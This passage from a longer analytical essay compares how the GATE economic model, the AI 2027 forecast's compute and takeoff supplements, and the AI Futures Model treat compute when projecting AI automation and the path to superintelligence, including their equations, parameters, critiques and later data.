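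The world total is nevertheless a good choice for studying economic automation. Copies of a trained model can run on any suitable chips, whichever company trained it. Owners with spare chips can rent them to whoever will pay most, which moves compute towards its most valuable use much as GATE's planner would. Spending on chips also has to come out of the world's income, and all buyers depend on the same supply chain, which limits the number of chips.

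This argument is much stronger for C_I than for D. Renting lets the whole economy use one set of chips efficiently, but it doesn't stop rivals from each training similar models. The argument also assumes that developers sell access to their best models. If the leading company kept its most capable system for internal research, the rest of the world's chips would have to run something weaker.

### The starting values

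The simulation begins in 2025 with these defaults:

| Quantity | Default value |
|---|---|
| World output | $110 trillion a year |
| Investment in compute | $200 billion a year |
| Spending on hardware research | $100 billion a year |
| Spending on software research | $5 billion a year |
| Compute per dollar of hardware (H) | 10^18 FLOP a year |
| Compute available to run AI | 10^28 FLOP a year |
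| Largest training run | 5 × 10^25 FLOP |

The investment figure comes from the roughly $50 billion that major AI firms together spent each quarter in 2024. Epoch AI estimated software research spending across the whole field by multiplying 50,000 researchers by $100,000 each. The training run figure is an estimate for one company's model, Google DeepMind's Gemini Ultra. GATE uses the research and training figures as starting values, and the planner controls both quantities from then on.

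*GATE* assumes surprisingly little compute for running AI. It cites estimates of 10^29 and 3 × 10^29 FLOP a year for the world, then lowers them to 10^28 because not all of that hardware could be used for AI. At the paper's figure of 3 × 10^22 FLOP a year for an H100, 10^28 is the output of about 330,000 H100s at full speed. Epoch AI has since estimated that OpenAI alone had the equivalent of 386,000 at the end of 2024. Real chips run well below full speed, so reaching 10^28 would take more of them, and the suggested range for this input extends up to 10^29. Still, the default run gives the whole world about as much compute as one leading developer had, so a single-firm version of GATE should take its fraction from a corrected world figure.

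### Investment, growth and dates

The planner starts by investing far more than the world does in reality. Epoch AI's announcement of the model, *GATE* (2025), reports that investment in compute may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level at the time, and that most of this spending comes before AI produces much of value. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, put optimal total AI spending for 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. The planner spends this much to bring full automation forward, because AI could then do all the work for which the world pays workers about $50 trillion a year.

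Epoch AI built three optional add-ons to temper these results. The first, an "R&D wedge", reduces the perceived returns to research because a company can't capture all the benefits of its discoveries. It is the closest GATE comes to having competing firms, and it barely changes the initial investment. The second adds uncertainty, with a 50% chance that AI will never do more than 30% of tasks, and lowers the initial investment from 24% to around 15%. The third prevents people from moving to new tasks when AI takes over their old ones.

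Economic growth depends on how many tasks AI has automated:

- In the default run, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated 30% of tasks. It passes 30%, a common threshold for "explosive" growth, at somewhere between 50% and 70% of tasks.
- With all three add-ons, growth is 12% a year at 40% of tasks, and becomes explosive only around full automation.

In both cases, growth accelerates well before AI can do everything, which surprised Potlogea and Ho. They had expected the remaining human tasks to hold the economy back for longer.

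The evidence on timing is less precise. According to the announcement, the world can build enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades, even with modest returns to research, and the growth effects arrive over roughly a decade as automation spreads. This is the closest thing in GATE to a headline takeoff duration. It assumes that enough compute will eventually automate any task and that AI doesn't need robots or other equipment to replace physical labour. The default run is considerably faster at first. In it, the world economy grows 23% in 2027, which by the relationship above would mean that AI had automated about a third of tasks by then. Potlogea and Ho call this growth rate extremely unlikely. The add-ons slow the simulation, but Epoch AI reports their effects as investment and growth rates, not as a delay in years.

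The planner's unrealistically high investment should make GATE's dates too early, but the steep cost of expanding quickly limits the effect. With a starting stock of 10^28 FLOP a year, spending $200 billion adds chips at a rate of about 1.3 times the stock per year. Spending a hundred times as much, $20 trillion, raises that rate only fourfold, to about 5.1 times the stock per year. Cutting investment to realistic levels would therefore reduce the supply of new chips by a smaller proportion, though the difference would still be large if it lasted several years.

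Epoch AI says that GATE's results are conditional on its assumptions and aren't the organisation's forecasts. It recommends the model for its qualitative patterns and warns that some parameter settings produce errors in the optimisation. Epoch AI's later article *How close is AI to taking my job* describes the model as having over forty parameters and a "clunky" solution method.

### Near full automation

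According to Epoch AI, GATE's predictions are particularly unreliable near and after full automation. Training in GATE is valuable mainly because it increases the share of tasks AI can do, so the planner stops training altogether once that share reaches 100%. Real developers would probably continue, because AI that could do things no human can would also be valuable. Because the planner anticipates full automation, it also has less reason to invest in training shortly beforehand, which makes the predictions for that period suspect too.

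GATE also leaves out technological progress outside AI. It holds general productivity constant, so AI can increase the number of workers but can't invent a better engine or a new drug. The model's growth after full automation is therefore likely to be too slow. *GATE* says that letting AI speed up general research would often produce growth without limit, and the planner can't sensibly maximise consumption that becomes infinite.

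*GATE* may project full automation too early, because the largest training runs it assumes may not be feasible. It cites work by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, who found that the time needed to move data between chips could severely limit training beyond about 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP. The default run needs 10^34 effective FLOP for full automation. Even with the maximum 10,000-fold improvement in software, at least 10^30 FLOP would have to be physical computation, which is within that range.

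### Why AI research can't take off on its own

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the paper for Epoch AI, made the sharpest criticism. He thought GATE showed better than earlier models how AI revenue pays for more chip factories. But he considered its assumptions about takeoff "fatal" because, in his view, they amount to ignoring AI that is faster or better than people. He couldn't see how the model accounted for AI becoming a more effective researcher as training runs grow, or for AI changing how quickly factories can be built. When he ran the website's fast scenario, set at the 95th percentile, it was much slower than his median expectation.

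Greenblatt also pointed out that GATE sets aside no compute for research experiments, although he believed that laboratories used more compute for research than for training or useful inference. The only input to GATE's software equation is money, and a dollar buys the same progress wherever it is spent. If software progress depended on experiments, the model would have to specify whose chips ran them and who learned the results, so leaving experiments out makes using a world total seem less of a problem than it is.

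*AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes both Davidson's model and GATE as showing how automated AI research would shorten timelines. GATE shows this only indirectly, because AI makes the world richer and a richer world spends more on research, but no AI system in the model works as a researcher. *GATE* defends using money as the input on the grounds that this avoids tracking human and AI labour separately, and that human labour will matter less as AI automates research. A modeller who expects human researchers to remain a bottleneck can lower λ.

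GATE's published values leave it unclear how strongly software research responds to investment. The documentation gives the returns to this research, λ/φ, as 1.25. Returns above 1 lead to accelerating growth, while returns below 1 mean that progress slows even as investment rises. The paper lists λ as 0.14 and φ as 0.32, a ratio of 0.44. The discrepancy seems to arise because the paper calculates φ using a λ of 0.4, an estimate for researchers' labour, and then uses the lower λ for money.

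Potlogea and Ho's June 2025 article comes closest to a reply. They acknowledge that some AI researchers find GATE far too conservative, and agree that a software intelligence explosion, as usually described, can't happen in GATE. Software efficiency could rise by several orders of magnitude in a year there only if the whole economy grew absurdly fast, for instance by more than 1,000%.

With the default values, improving software tenfold in one year would require 3.3 times its starting growth rate. Because λ is only 0.14, that would take about 5,000 times the starting budget, or $25 trillion, even if ideas got no harder to find. A hundredfold improvement would take some $3,500 trillion, more than thirty times the world's annual output.

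## AI 2027: a leading company whose share of world compute grows

Unlike GATE, which has no companies, *AI 2027* is mostly about one, the fictional OpenBrain, which uses its own AI systems to speed up its research. The AI Futures Project published the scenario in April 2025, and its numbers come from two supplements. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) estimates how many chips such a company would have through the end of 2027. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimate how long it would take to get from AI that can do all of the company's coding to superintelligence. Their estimates mostly don't depend on Dean's chip counts.

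### Forty times the compute

Dean puts the world's stock of AI chips at 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 and expects 100 million by December 2027. The stock would grow 2.25-fold a year, with better chips contributing a factor of 1.35 and higher production a factor of 1.65. High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins memory to processors, limit production. Dean thinks chip factories have plenty of spare capacity, because AI chips used at most 3% of the capacity of TSMC's two most advanced processes in 2023.

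The leading company's compute grows faster than the world's because its share also rises. Dean uses OpenAI as the example and estimates that it had 460,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, about 5% of a world stock of 8.5 million. In the forecast, it has 20% of 100 million three years later, or about 43 times as much compute. The world's stock grows nearly 12-fold and the company's share a little under 4-fold, which Dean rounds to 10 and 4, for 40-fold growth overall. Elsewhere in the supplement, the shares of leading companies only "roughly" triple, partly because Dean measures some growth from December 2024 and some from March 2025.

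In the summary, Dean projects that the largest two or three developers will each have 15% to 20% of the world's AI compute by the end of 2027, up from 5% to 10% in early 2025. That share would be 15 to 20 million H100-equivalents. In the detailed projection, only two developers are in that range, OpenAI with 20% and Google's frontier AI work with 16%. xAI has 12%, Anthropic 11% and Meta's frontier work 6%.

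Dean gives several reasons for this concentration, most of them financial. The leading company's revenue reaches $140 billion in 2027, so its cloud partners agree to build for it and it can spend about $90 billion on its own data centres. Smaller cloud companies and their customers are crowded out. Google and Meta can raise their developers' shares by moving chips they already own away from the systems that recommend videos and advertisements. Dean estimates that both companies used about 30% of their AI compute for frontier work in 2024, and projects that Google will use 90% and Meta 80% by the end of 2027.

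A lead also reinforces itself, because a company with better AI earns more, buys more chips and automates more of its research. Dean considers this one of the more uncertain parts of the forecast and says the "leading AI company" could stand for any of the top one to three companies.

Dean calculates the size of training runs much as Davidson does, but gets the fraction of world compute in a run by multiplying the company's share of world compute by the part of its fleet that it uses for training. For Agent-2, which OpenBrain trains from April 2026 to March 2027, this is 14% × 36%, or 5% of the world's compute for a year, compared with Davidson's ceiling of 10%. The fraction falls to 3.6% for Agent-4 in late 2027, even though OpenBrain's share is still rising, because the company needs the chips for research.

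### What the company does with its chips

| Use of the leading company's compute | 2024 | 2026 | Last quarter of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Generating synthetic training data | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| Average fleet, H100-equivalents | 250,000 | 4 million | 15 million |

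Compute for experiments changes the most, rising from about 10,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to more than 5 million at the end of 2027. Running the AI researchers takes only 6% of the company's compute, enough for 600,000 copies working at roughly 40 times human speed. Dean doesn't give them more because research labour is already abundant by then, and extra copies would take chips from the experiments whose results the existing copies are waiting for.

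Dean calls this division a best guess, and the 2024 column looks doubtful. Epoch AI estimates that experiments took most of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, while Dean gives them a tenth as much as training runs. Different definitions may explain some of the gap, since what Dean counts as training or synthetic data could count as research elsewhere. But if laboratories were already using much of their compute for experiments, OpenBrain can't increase that share ninefold, and its experiment compute will grow at a rate closer to that of its total compute.

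### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that OpenBrain has a superhuman coder in March 2027. They define this as AI that does the coding involved in AI research as well as the company's best engineer and 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers.

The next milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, which meets the same standard for all of AI research, including choosing experiments. Then comes a superintelligent AI researcher, whose lead over the best human researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the company's median researcher, measured on a logarithmic scale. The last is artificial superintelligence, which has a similar advantage over the best human professionals in every cognitive task.

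For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long human researchers would need without AI help. They then divide that time by a speed-up, which they call the AI R&D progress multiplier.

| Milestone | Human-only time to the next milestone | Speed-up of software research | Median date | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 4 years, with a 15% chance of zero | 5 | March 2027 | March 2027 |
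| Superhuman AI researcher | 19 years | 25 | July 2027 | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 95 years | 250 | November 2027 | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | n/a | 2,000 | April 2028 | December 2027 |

The four-year figure combines several possibilities. The coder may already be a superhuman researcher, or it may need only new training environments, which would take people about two years to build. It may instead need more training compute than the company has, or a scientific advance, either of which would take people about five years.

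The 19 years come from a rule of diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose it takes 10 years of human research to reach an AI as good as the company's median researcher and 5 more to reach the superhuman one, which multiplies total effort by 1.5. The next gap is twice as large, so effort must grow by 1.5 twice, from 15 years to nearly 34, an increase of about 19. They extend the same rule to get the 95 years.

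The speed-up rises during each step, so the division isn't quite simple. If T is the human-only time and the speed-up grows exponentially from a to b as researchers cross the gap, then

calendar time = T × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a).

With the median inputs, the three steps take 0.40, 0.30 and 0.16 years. The medians in Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.16. Most of the difference comes from the chance that the first step takes no time. The time humans alone would need grows with each step, but the speed-up grows faster, so the last and hardest step is the shortest.

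The median for the whole takeoff is about one year, more than the sum of the three steps' medians, because each step could take a very long time. The 80% range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100. Forecasters at the company FutureSearch, whom Kokotajlo and Lifland consulted, expected slower progress, with medians of 0.55 years for the first step and one year for the second.

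### Where compute enters the durations

The formula has no term for compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland define the human-only times for a fixed supply of hardware, a fixed number of researchers and training runs no larger than the superhuman coder's. They define the speed-up by comparing the leading project with and without AI assistance, and neither version is allowed to add much compute. According to a footnote, the compute for experiments and training stays at the level available when the company trained the superhuman coder.

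Dean projects that OpenBrain's fleet will grow from 7 million H100-equivalents in the first quarter of 2027 to 15 million in the last. The takeoff forecast leaves out this growth, which Kokotajlo and Lifland list among the things they didn't have time to model. Including it would presumably make takeoff faster. The rising share of world compute therefore helps OpenBrain reach the superhuman coder, but doesn't affect the forecast for the year that follows.

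Kokotajlo and Lifland use one number from Dean's forecast as an illustration. With about 10 million H100-equivalents, OpenBrain could run 200,000 copies of a superhuman researcher on 5% of its compute. They consider these equivalent to 50,000 agents that each work 30 times as fast as the best humans. The simulation doesn't use this figure, because the number of agents is part of the milestone's definition. A company with a tenth of the chips and the same number of human researchers would need AI that took a tenth as much compute to run before it had a "superhuman coder". Under this definition, a shortage of chips delays the start of the takeoff but can leave its length unchanged.

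Compute matters most in the authors' estimates of the speed-ups. To estimate the speed-up from superhuman researchers, they imagine that everyone at OpenBrain works 30 times as fast, which leaves each person with a thirtieth of the compute per hour of subjective time. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that having a tenth of the compute would slow their work to 60% of its present speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lower this to 40% for frontier laboratories, which depend more on large experiments.

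In the notation k × C^a, 40% corresponds to an exponent of about 0.4. They extrapolate to a thirtieth of the compute and get 22% of the original speed, so work that is 30 times faster yields only about 7 times the progress. (Their formula gives 26%, or nearly 8 times.) They then multiply this by 3 for having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for making everyone as good as the best researcher, and take off roughly half because the AI systems would all think alike, which gives 26.

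Another survey produced almost the same estimate. Five current or former employees of frontier AI companies considered a company with 30 copies of each colleague, all working 30 times as fast, while compute grew at its usual rate. On average, they estimated that AI progress would be about 5 times as fast as it is now. Kokotajlo and Lifland double this to get the speedup for software alone, since they attribute half of current progress to training compute, then multiply by 2.5 for quality, which gives 24. The two estimates aren't independent, because both use this factor of 2.5. A third method, which multiplied together the effects of the separate ways AI researchers could help, gave 417, which they rejected as too high.

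The fivefold speed-up for the superhuman coder also depends on compute, because most of it comes from using the same chips better. When coding takes almost no time, a company can give all its chips to its most important project and keep them busy. AI engineers can also find bugs before an experiment starts and stop it once the answer is clear. The gain from each of these is a guess, given as a range, such as 1.5 to 3 times for flexible priorities.

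Compute plays no explicit part in the two largest speed-ups. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight current and former researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all friends of theirs, how much faster their company would be if everyone were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, or 3.25 times from better "research taste" alone (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments). They place the superintelligent researcher two such jumps beyond the stage with a speed-up of 25. Since 3.25 squared is about 10, they raise the speed-up to 250, then multiply by another 8 for superintelligence.

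AI 2027 bases its takeoff on one company's compute, held fixed. Kokotajlo and Lifland set the conditions for the speed-up at OpenBrain's projected staff and chips. They explain in a footnote that AI can make better use of a large amount of compute than people can, so more chips would increase the speed-up, but they can't use their model to estimate by how much. It's less clear whose unaided research they compare AI against. They refer to "humanity" in one place and the leading project's researchers in another, and these groups could make progress at very different speeds.

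### Objections about compute

Some critics believe that compute drives AI progress far more than researchers do. Kokotajlo and Lifland summarise several versions of this view, including that experiments are scarcer than ideas and that better algorithms mostly come from adapting to larger scale. They agree that experiments need compute and say that their estimated speed-ups already account for this. In reply, they cite their survey, the very high pay of top researchers, and the steady improvement of AI models trained with a fixed amount of compute.

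This evidence shows that good researchers are valuable when each has today's amount of compute. It is much weaker evidence about researchers who have a thirtieth as much. The closest evidence on that is the poll of six people, who were asked only about a tenth of the compute, and the survey of five frontier-company employees, whose answers ranged from about 1.5 to 20 times the present pace. The evidence also doesn't rule out that larger scale led to the better algorithms, because the improvements at fixed cost came while the companies' compute was growing several-fold a year.

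The takeoff forecast also responds to Erdil and Barnett of Epoch AI, who argue that the returns to software research, r, are probably near or below 1 once one accounts for experiments and data. Software would then improve less than tenfold before progress slowed. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median for r is about 4. They think Davidson and Epoch AI miss the most important gains because they measure efficiency by how much less compute a new algorithm needs to match an old AI system. This measure leaves out new abilities that the old algorithm might not have reached with any amount of compute. They also think GATE's limit of a 10,000-fold improvement in software is far too low.

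Others apply Amdahl's law, under which the part of a process that can't be sped up limits how much faster the whole can go. If a tenth of research time can't be automated, research can't go more than ten times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland answer that an AI system with better research taste would get more from each experiment, even if experiments took as long as before. This is a sound reply to the simple version of the argument, but makes the forecast depend heavily on how far research taste can exceed the best human's. They guess that the room for improvement is at least a factor of 1,000.

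A commenter named Vladimir criticized Dean's chip forecast on technical grounds, pointing out that Nvidia's Rubin Ultra chips would have much more compute than the first Rubin chips and arrive about a year later, which gave companies a reason to wait before building very large clusters. Dean, replying online as romeo, agreed and said that the forecast predated Nvidia's announcement, but added that by 2027 the intelligence explosion would be creating urgent demand for experiment compute. The last part of the compute forecast therefore assumes some of the takeoff that readers might want to use it to predict.

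### The share forecast against later data

Dean's forecast for the leading company has held up well so far. Dean and Epoch AI use effectively the same unit, so their figures are comparable. For around the end of 2025, Dean gives the leader 9% of 18 million H100-equivalents, or 1.6 million. Epoch AI's median estimate for OpenAI is 1.74 million, or about 8.5% of the 20 million that chip makers had sold. In another online comment, posted as romeo, Dean had dismissed a news report that implied a far smaller fleet and had predicted that OpenAI would have at least a million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

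The starting point was less accurate. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 384,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and Anthropic had 209,000. Dean's figures were 460,000 and 360,000. Both companies started lower and grew faster than Dean expected. So did the world's stock of compute, which roughly tripled in 2025, while Dean expected it to little more than double.

The evidence for 2026 consists of power capacity and growth rates. Dylan Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have more than 5 gigawatts by the end of the year. Epoch AI estimated in May that this much capacity would mean another fourfold increase in compute, which would give OpenAI about 7 million H100-equivalents, the same as Dean's figure for the leading company in the first quarter of 2027. OpenAI's internal forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027 is also consistent with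 Dean's estimate of about 10.

The world total may be larger than Dean expected. Chip sales were about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025. If they grow 2.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI has measured since 2024, the total sold will reach about 53 million by the end of 2026 and 137 million a year later, compared with Dean's 40 million and 100 million. Patel estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together are taking about 30% of the compute added in 2026 and will take 40% to 50% in 2027. That would give them 34% to 40% of all chips sold by the end of 2027, or 17% to 20% each if their shares were equal, which is within Dean's range for the largest developers. Their combined share is uncertain because Patel appears to count in gigawatts and because some of Anthropic's compute belongs to clouds that sell access to its models.

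Dean did worse at predicting who else would gain. Dean expected xAI to add 1.3 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and eventually use 12% of the world's compute. xAI had about 615,000 in total at the end of that year, and has since rented a large data centre to Anthropic.

AI Futures Project compared its scenario with events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found compute growth mostly on pace, with a possible exception for the largest training run. Dean forecast that OpenBrain would train Agent-1 with 4 × 10^27 FLOP between July 2025 and February 2026, four times as much as the run before it. The group's best guess in early 2026 was that no company had yet done a larger run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025.

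Overall, the quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Chips arrived roughly on time in 2025, but AI's speed-up of research was behind schedule, which is one reason the AI Futures Project's successor model puts full coding automation three to five years later. If everything continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in compute and staff.

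The scenario also overstated OpenBrain's lead. It put rivals three to nine months behind, but the AI Futures Project judged the real gap between the top American companies to be two months at most. In the takeoff forecast, the step from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher takes about four months. With a lead of two months or less, a rival would have its own superhuman coder before OpenBrain finished that step, so at least two companies would be going through takeoff at the same time, each on its own share of the world's chips.

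## The AI Futures Model: the December 2025 successor to the AI 2027 forecast

The AI 2027 takeoff forecast held the leading company's chips fixed and had no term for compute. The AI Futures Project published the forecast's successor, the AI Futures Model, in December 2025. The new model makes compute an explicit input to software research and lets the supply keep growing during takeoff. It also uses a single simulation to forecast when takeoff starts and how long it lasts, instead of forecasting them separately.

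The first stage of the simulation ends with an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a company's whole coding staff while using 5% of its compute. This is a weaker standard than AI 2027's superhuman coder, so takeoff starts earlier by definition. The second stage ends when AI also matches the company's best researcher at research taste. The third leads to superintelligence, defined much as it was in AI 2027.

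With Lifland's central parameters, the AI Futures Model predicts a superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than the old model did. Treating experiment compute as an input adds about one of those years, and slower growth in the leading project's compute and staff adds about another. Lower estimates of how much AI speeds up research before the superhuman coder arrives add two more, and other parameter changes add the last year.

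### One company's chips, growing more slowly

The compute series describes the leading AI project, and the AI Futures Project sets the budgets for AI workers as fractions of that company's supply. A national total appears only in the definition of one late milestone, AI that outperforms top human experts. It must be able to do any tenth of America's remote jobs using half of the country's AI compute. This requirement does not affect how fast the company's research goes.

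Growth in compute and human staff slows over time in the AI Futures Model, as the AI Futures Project confirmed to a reader. The reasons include limits on chip production, investment, energy and recruitment. In Thomas Kwa's simplified model, described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029. The annual factor then falls steadily from 2 in 2030 to 1.25 in 2058, and Kwa says this decline approximates the AI Futures Model's series after 2030. On that path, compute grows about 1.7-fold in 2040.

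Dean had the leading company's compute growing 3.4-fold a year, and OpenAI's actual growth in 2024 and 2025 was faster. A slowdown after 2030 is plausible for a company that already has a large share of the world's chips, but the growth assumed for the years before then may be too low if it resembles Kwa's. The modellers kept the December series when they revised the model later in 2026, although one of them had come to expect more capital spending.

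### From experiments to better software

Kwa also summarised the equations in the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the forum version of the December post, after talking with members of the team for about an hour. The model divides the company's compute in fixed percentages between training, experiments and running AI coders, so experiment compute grows at the same rate as the total. In Dean's forecast, experiment compute grew much faster than the total because the company moved chips into experiments as takeoff approached.

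AI coders and human coders add up to the company's coding labour, L. The tasks that AI can't yet do hold back the total, much as they do in Davidson's model. Coding labour then combines with experiment compute, C_x, to give experiment throughput, X:

X = [α × (C_x^ζ)^ρ + (1 − α) × (L^λ)^ρ]^(1/ρ).

The exponents λ and ζ represent diminishing returns. With the default λ of 0.5, quadrupling coding labour doubles its contribution, and with ζ at 0.65, ten times the experiment compute contributes 4.5 times as much. The weight α sets the relative importance of compute, and ρ determines how well one input can replace the other. The median ρ of −0.155 makes the two inputs slight complements, so unlimited coding labour can't produce unlimited progress on a fixed number of chips.

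The rest of the loop is shorter:

research effort = T × X

growth rate of S = research effort × S^(−β)

E = C_train × S.

T is research taste, S is software efficiency, C_train is training compute and E is effective compute. As E rises, AI gets better at coding and at choosing experiments, which increases L and T. The exponent β makes further improvements harder to find as software gets better.

Research taste is what allows progress to accelerate when the chips don't increase. Better coders eventually have to wait for experiments, but better taste makes every experiment more valuable. The AI Futures Project calls the extreme case a "taste-only singularity", in which improvements in taste alone make each doubling of research speed arrive sooner than the last. If taste doubles m times for every doubling of effective compute, each doubling of research speed takes

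b = 2^(β/m − 1)

times as long as the one before. The central values are 0.315 for β and 0.248 for m, so each doubling takes 20% longer and progress from taste alone slows down. The parameters are uncertain enough that doublings get faster in 38% of simulations. In 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in AI 2027.

Kwa's simpler model uses a Cobb-Douglas function for labour and compute, which corresponds to setting ρ to zero. Lifland objected that unlimited compute would then give unlimited progress even with a fixed number of researchers. Kwa didn't find this so implausible, since a laboratory with unlimited compute might reach superintelligence within weeks and then use it to find algorithms that people would need billions of years to discover. Kwa also argued that the choice of function matters little because the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period.

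The equation may not apply to superhuman researchers. Kwa pointed out that its parameters come from questions about human researchers, while a superhuman one might get the same information from much smaller experiments. In that case, a shortage of chips would matter less than the equation implies. Another commenter suggested it could matter more, because researchers acquire taste by running experiments and their taste goes out of date as the field moves on. The model ties taste to effective compute, which depends on experiments only indirectly. If the commenter is right, a company with few chips would run fewer experiments and also get worse at choosing them.

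### Whose history the parameters fit

Much of the evidence for the equation is judgement. The modellers polled AI researchers on how much a tenfold cut in experiment compute would slow their work. They also estimated how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research, with a 90% range of 2 to 201 times. To estimate how fast taste improves, they looked at how quickly AI had moved through the range of human performance on other measures. One commenter asked what data had determined β and why past rates should hold once AI helps with the research, but got no reply.

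The model's closest link to measured progress is the coding time horizon from the research organisation METR, which is the length of coding tasks, measured by how long they take people, that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. The modellers first simulate progress without AI assistance to relate the time horizons of past systems to effective compute. They then extrapolate to the horizon they think an Automated Coder needs, which Lifland puts at 125 years of human work. This determines the effective compute at which takeoff begins.

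METR's trend follows the best systems from several companies, so the model combines progress across the field with one company's compute. If the leading company stopped exchanging ideas with its rivals during takeoff, the model would overestimate how fast AI would progress, even though it uses the right company's compute.

### Five years in the model, two in Lifland's judgement

All the figures below measure the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence.

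| Estimate | Chance of less than 1 year | Chance of less than 3 years | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with Lifland's parameters | 26% | 43% | 5 years |
| Lifland's overall forecast | 30% | 60% | 2 years |
| Kokotajlo's overall forecast | n/a | n/a | 1.5 years |

Lifland expects a faster takeoff than the model projects, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy, which could ease the limit on compute. Lifland also thinks a company with abundant AI labour would work around that limit by switching to research that needs fewer experiments.

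The simulations give a 38% chance that takeoff, measured instead from the superhuman coder, is at least as fast as AI 2027's median of about a year. Very slow takeoffs are also less likely than in the old forecast. The AI Futures Project attributes this mainly to compute growth, based on what it calls a shallow investigation. When AI's improvements to its own software stall, the company can still reach superintelligence by adding chips.

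Takeoff appears to last longer in the model when those chips arrive more slowly. In the forum comments, a reader noticed that changing a setting for the growth of coding time horizons lengthened takeoff from 2.7 years to more than 4, although the setting should only affect when takeoff begins. One of the modellers suspected that the change had delayed takeoff until compute was growing more slowly. As a test, the modeller used two different settings to move the Automated Coder to around the start of 2040, and takeoff lasted four years and two months both times. The modeller later added that delaying takeoff also changes how efficient the AI coders are when it begins, but still guessed that compute growth had the larger effect.

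Kokotajlo isn't sure that later takeoffs would be slower. By 2040 the company would have accumulated an enormous number of chips, and the first methods to automate research might use them wastefully, leaving plenty of room for quick improvement. The test accounts for slower growth in compute but may miss the advantage of starting with more of it.

The start date has since moved earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's forecast moved by a similar amount. In the model, an earlier start means compute grows faster during takeoff.

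### How a fleet becomes a training budget

The commenter who noticed the change in takeoff length also asked why the model fixes the percentage of compute for each use instead of letting the company choose the best division. One of the modellers, posting as bhalstead, replied that the team had expected other questions to matter more, and that it was unclear what "best" should mean. A company that wants the most capable AI possible by the end of the year should use all its compute for experiments at first, then switch entirely to training, but building such deadlines into the model seemed unnatural to bhalstead.

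The same modeller suggested calculating an average training budget over the year. If a company does one frontier training run a year, the budget is

company's H100-equivalents × fraction in the frontier training system × fraction of the year spent training.

If a company with OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents used a fifth of them for a three-month run, its training budget would average 87,000 H100-equivalents over the year, or 5% of the fleet. Doubling the run's length would double the budget without adding chips. It would also delay the benefit of newer algorithms, because a run mostly uses the methods available when it begins. The modeller thought this would make it messy to choose the training system's size, the run's length and the experiment budget together.

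A simpler check is to move one chip from running AI coders to running experiments. If the company has divided its compute well, the resulting loss and gain in research should cancel out. The modeller expected that they wouldn't in the AI Futures Model. A company that could correct the imbalance would get more research from the same chips, so the model's fixed compute percentages probably make takeoff somewhat too slow.

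Another commenter doubted that laboratories were short of experiment compute, since they could reassign chips that serve customers to research. A company could do this once, perhaps doubling its research compute, but would then need new chips for further growth. The model cannot represent such a reassignment during takeoff.

### A tenfold cut in compute

Later in 2026 the modellers began to simulate the leading company's training run explicitly. In the December version, E = C_train × S applies today's algorithms to all the training compute the company has ever used, as if each discovery improved old training runs without any further training. This makes it hard to model a company that loses most of its chips. Cutting C_train tenfold would make its AI instantly less capable, although the company would still have its best model. Leaving C_train unchanged would let capability keep rising with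 S, even though the company would have far less compute to apply its new algorithms.

The revised version uses

annual increase in E = P × S,

where P is the training compute the company uses per year. A better algorithm now helps only the compute spent after its discovery. This change makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely.

The modellers also tested a smaller fleet directly by comparing two simulations that freeze compute and human labour when AI reaches a given milestone. In one, the company also loses nine tenths of its compute for experiments, AI researchers and training. It then takes about six times as long as in the other to reach the next milestone, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times.

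The equations explain why the answer is less than ten. When experiments are the bottleneck, research effort depends on compute to the power ζ, so a tenfold cut makes research 4.5 times slower. The company also has less compute for training and needs better algorithms to reach the same capability, and β makes those harder to find. Once growth has settled down after the cut, the two effects combine to give

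slowdown = 10^((ζ + β) / (1 + β)).

With ζ at 0.65 and β at 0.315, progress is 5.4 times slower, close to the simulated median. If the cut comes two years before the Automated Coder, the median slowdown falls to about 5 times.

These figures compare chip fleets that stay the same size. The simulations behind the five-year median in the table include growing compute, so multiplying that median by six would be a mistake. The true slowdown could be larger than the test suggests, because the revised model treats training as a single continuous run. Some advances require a company to restart training from scratch, which takes much longer with a tenth of the chips.

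## Forethought: a software intelligence explosion on fixed compute

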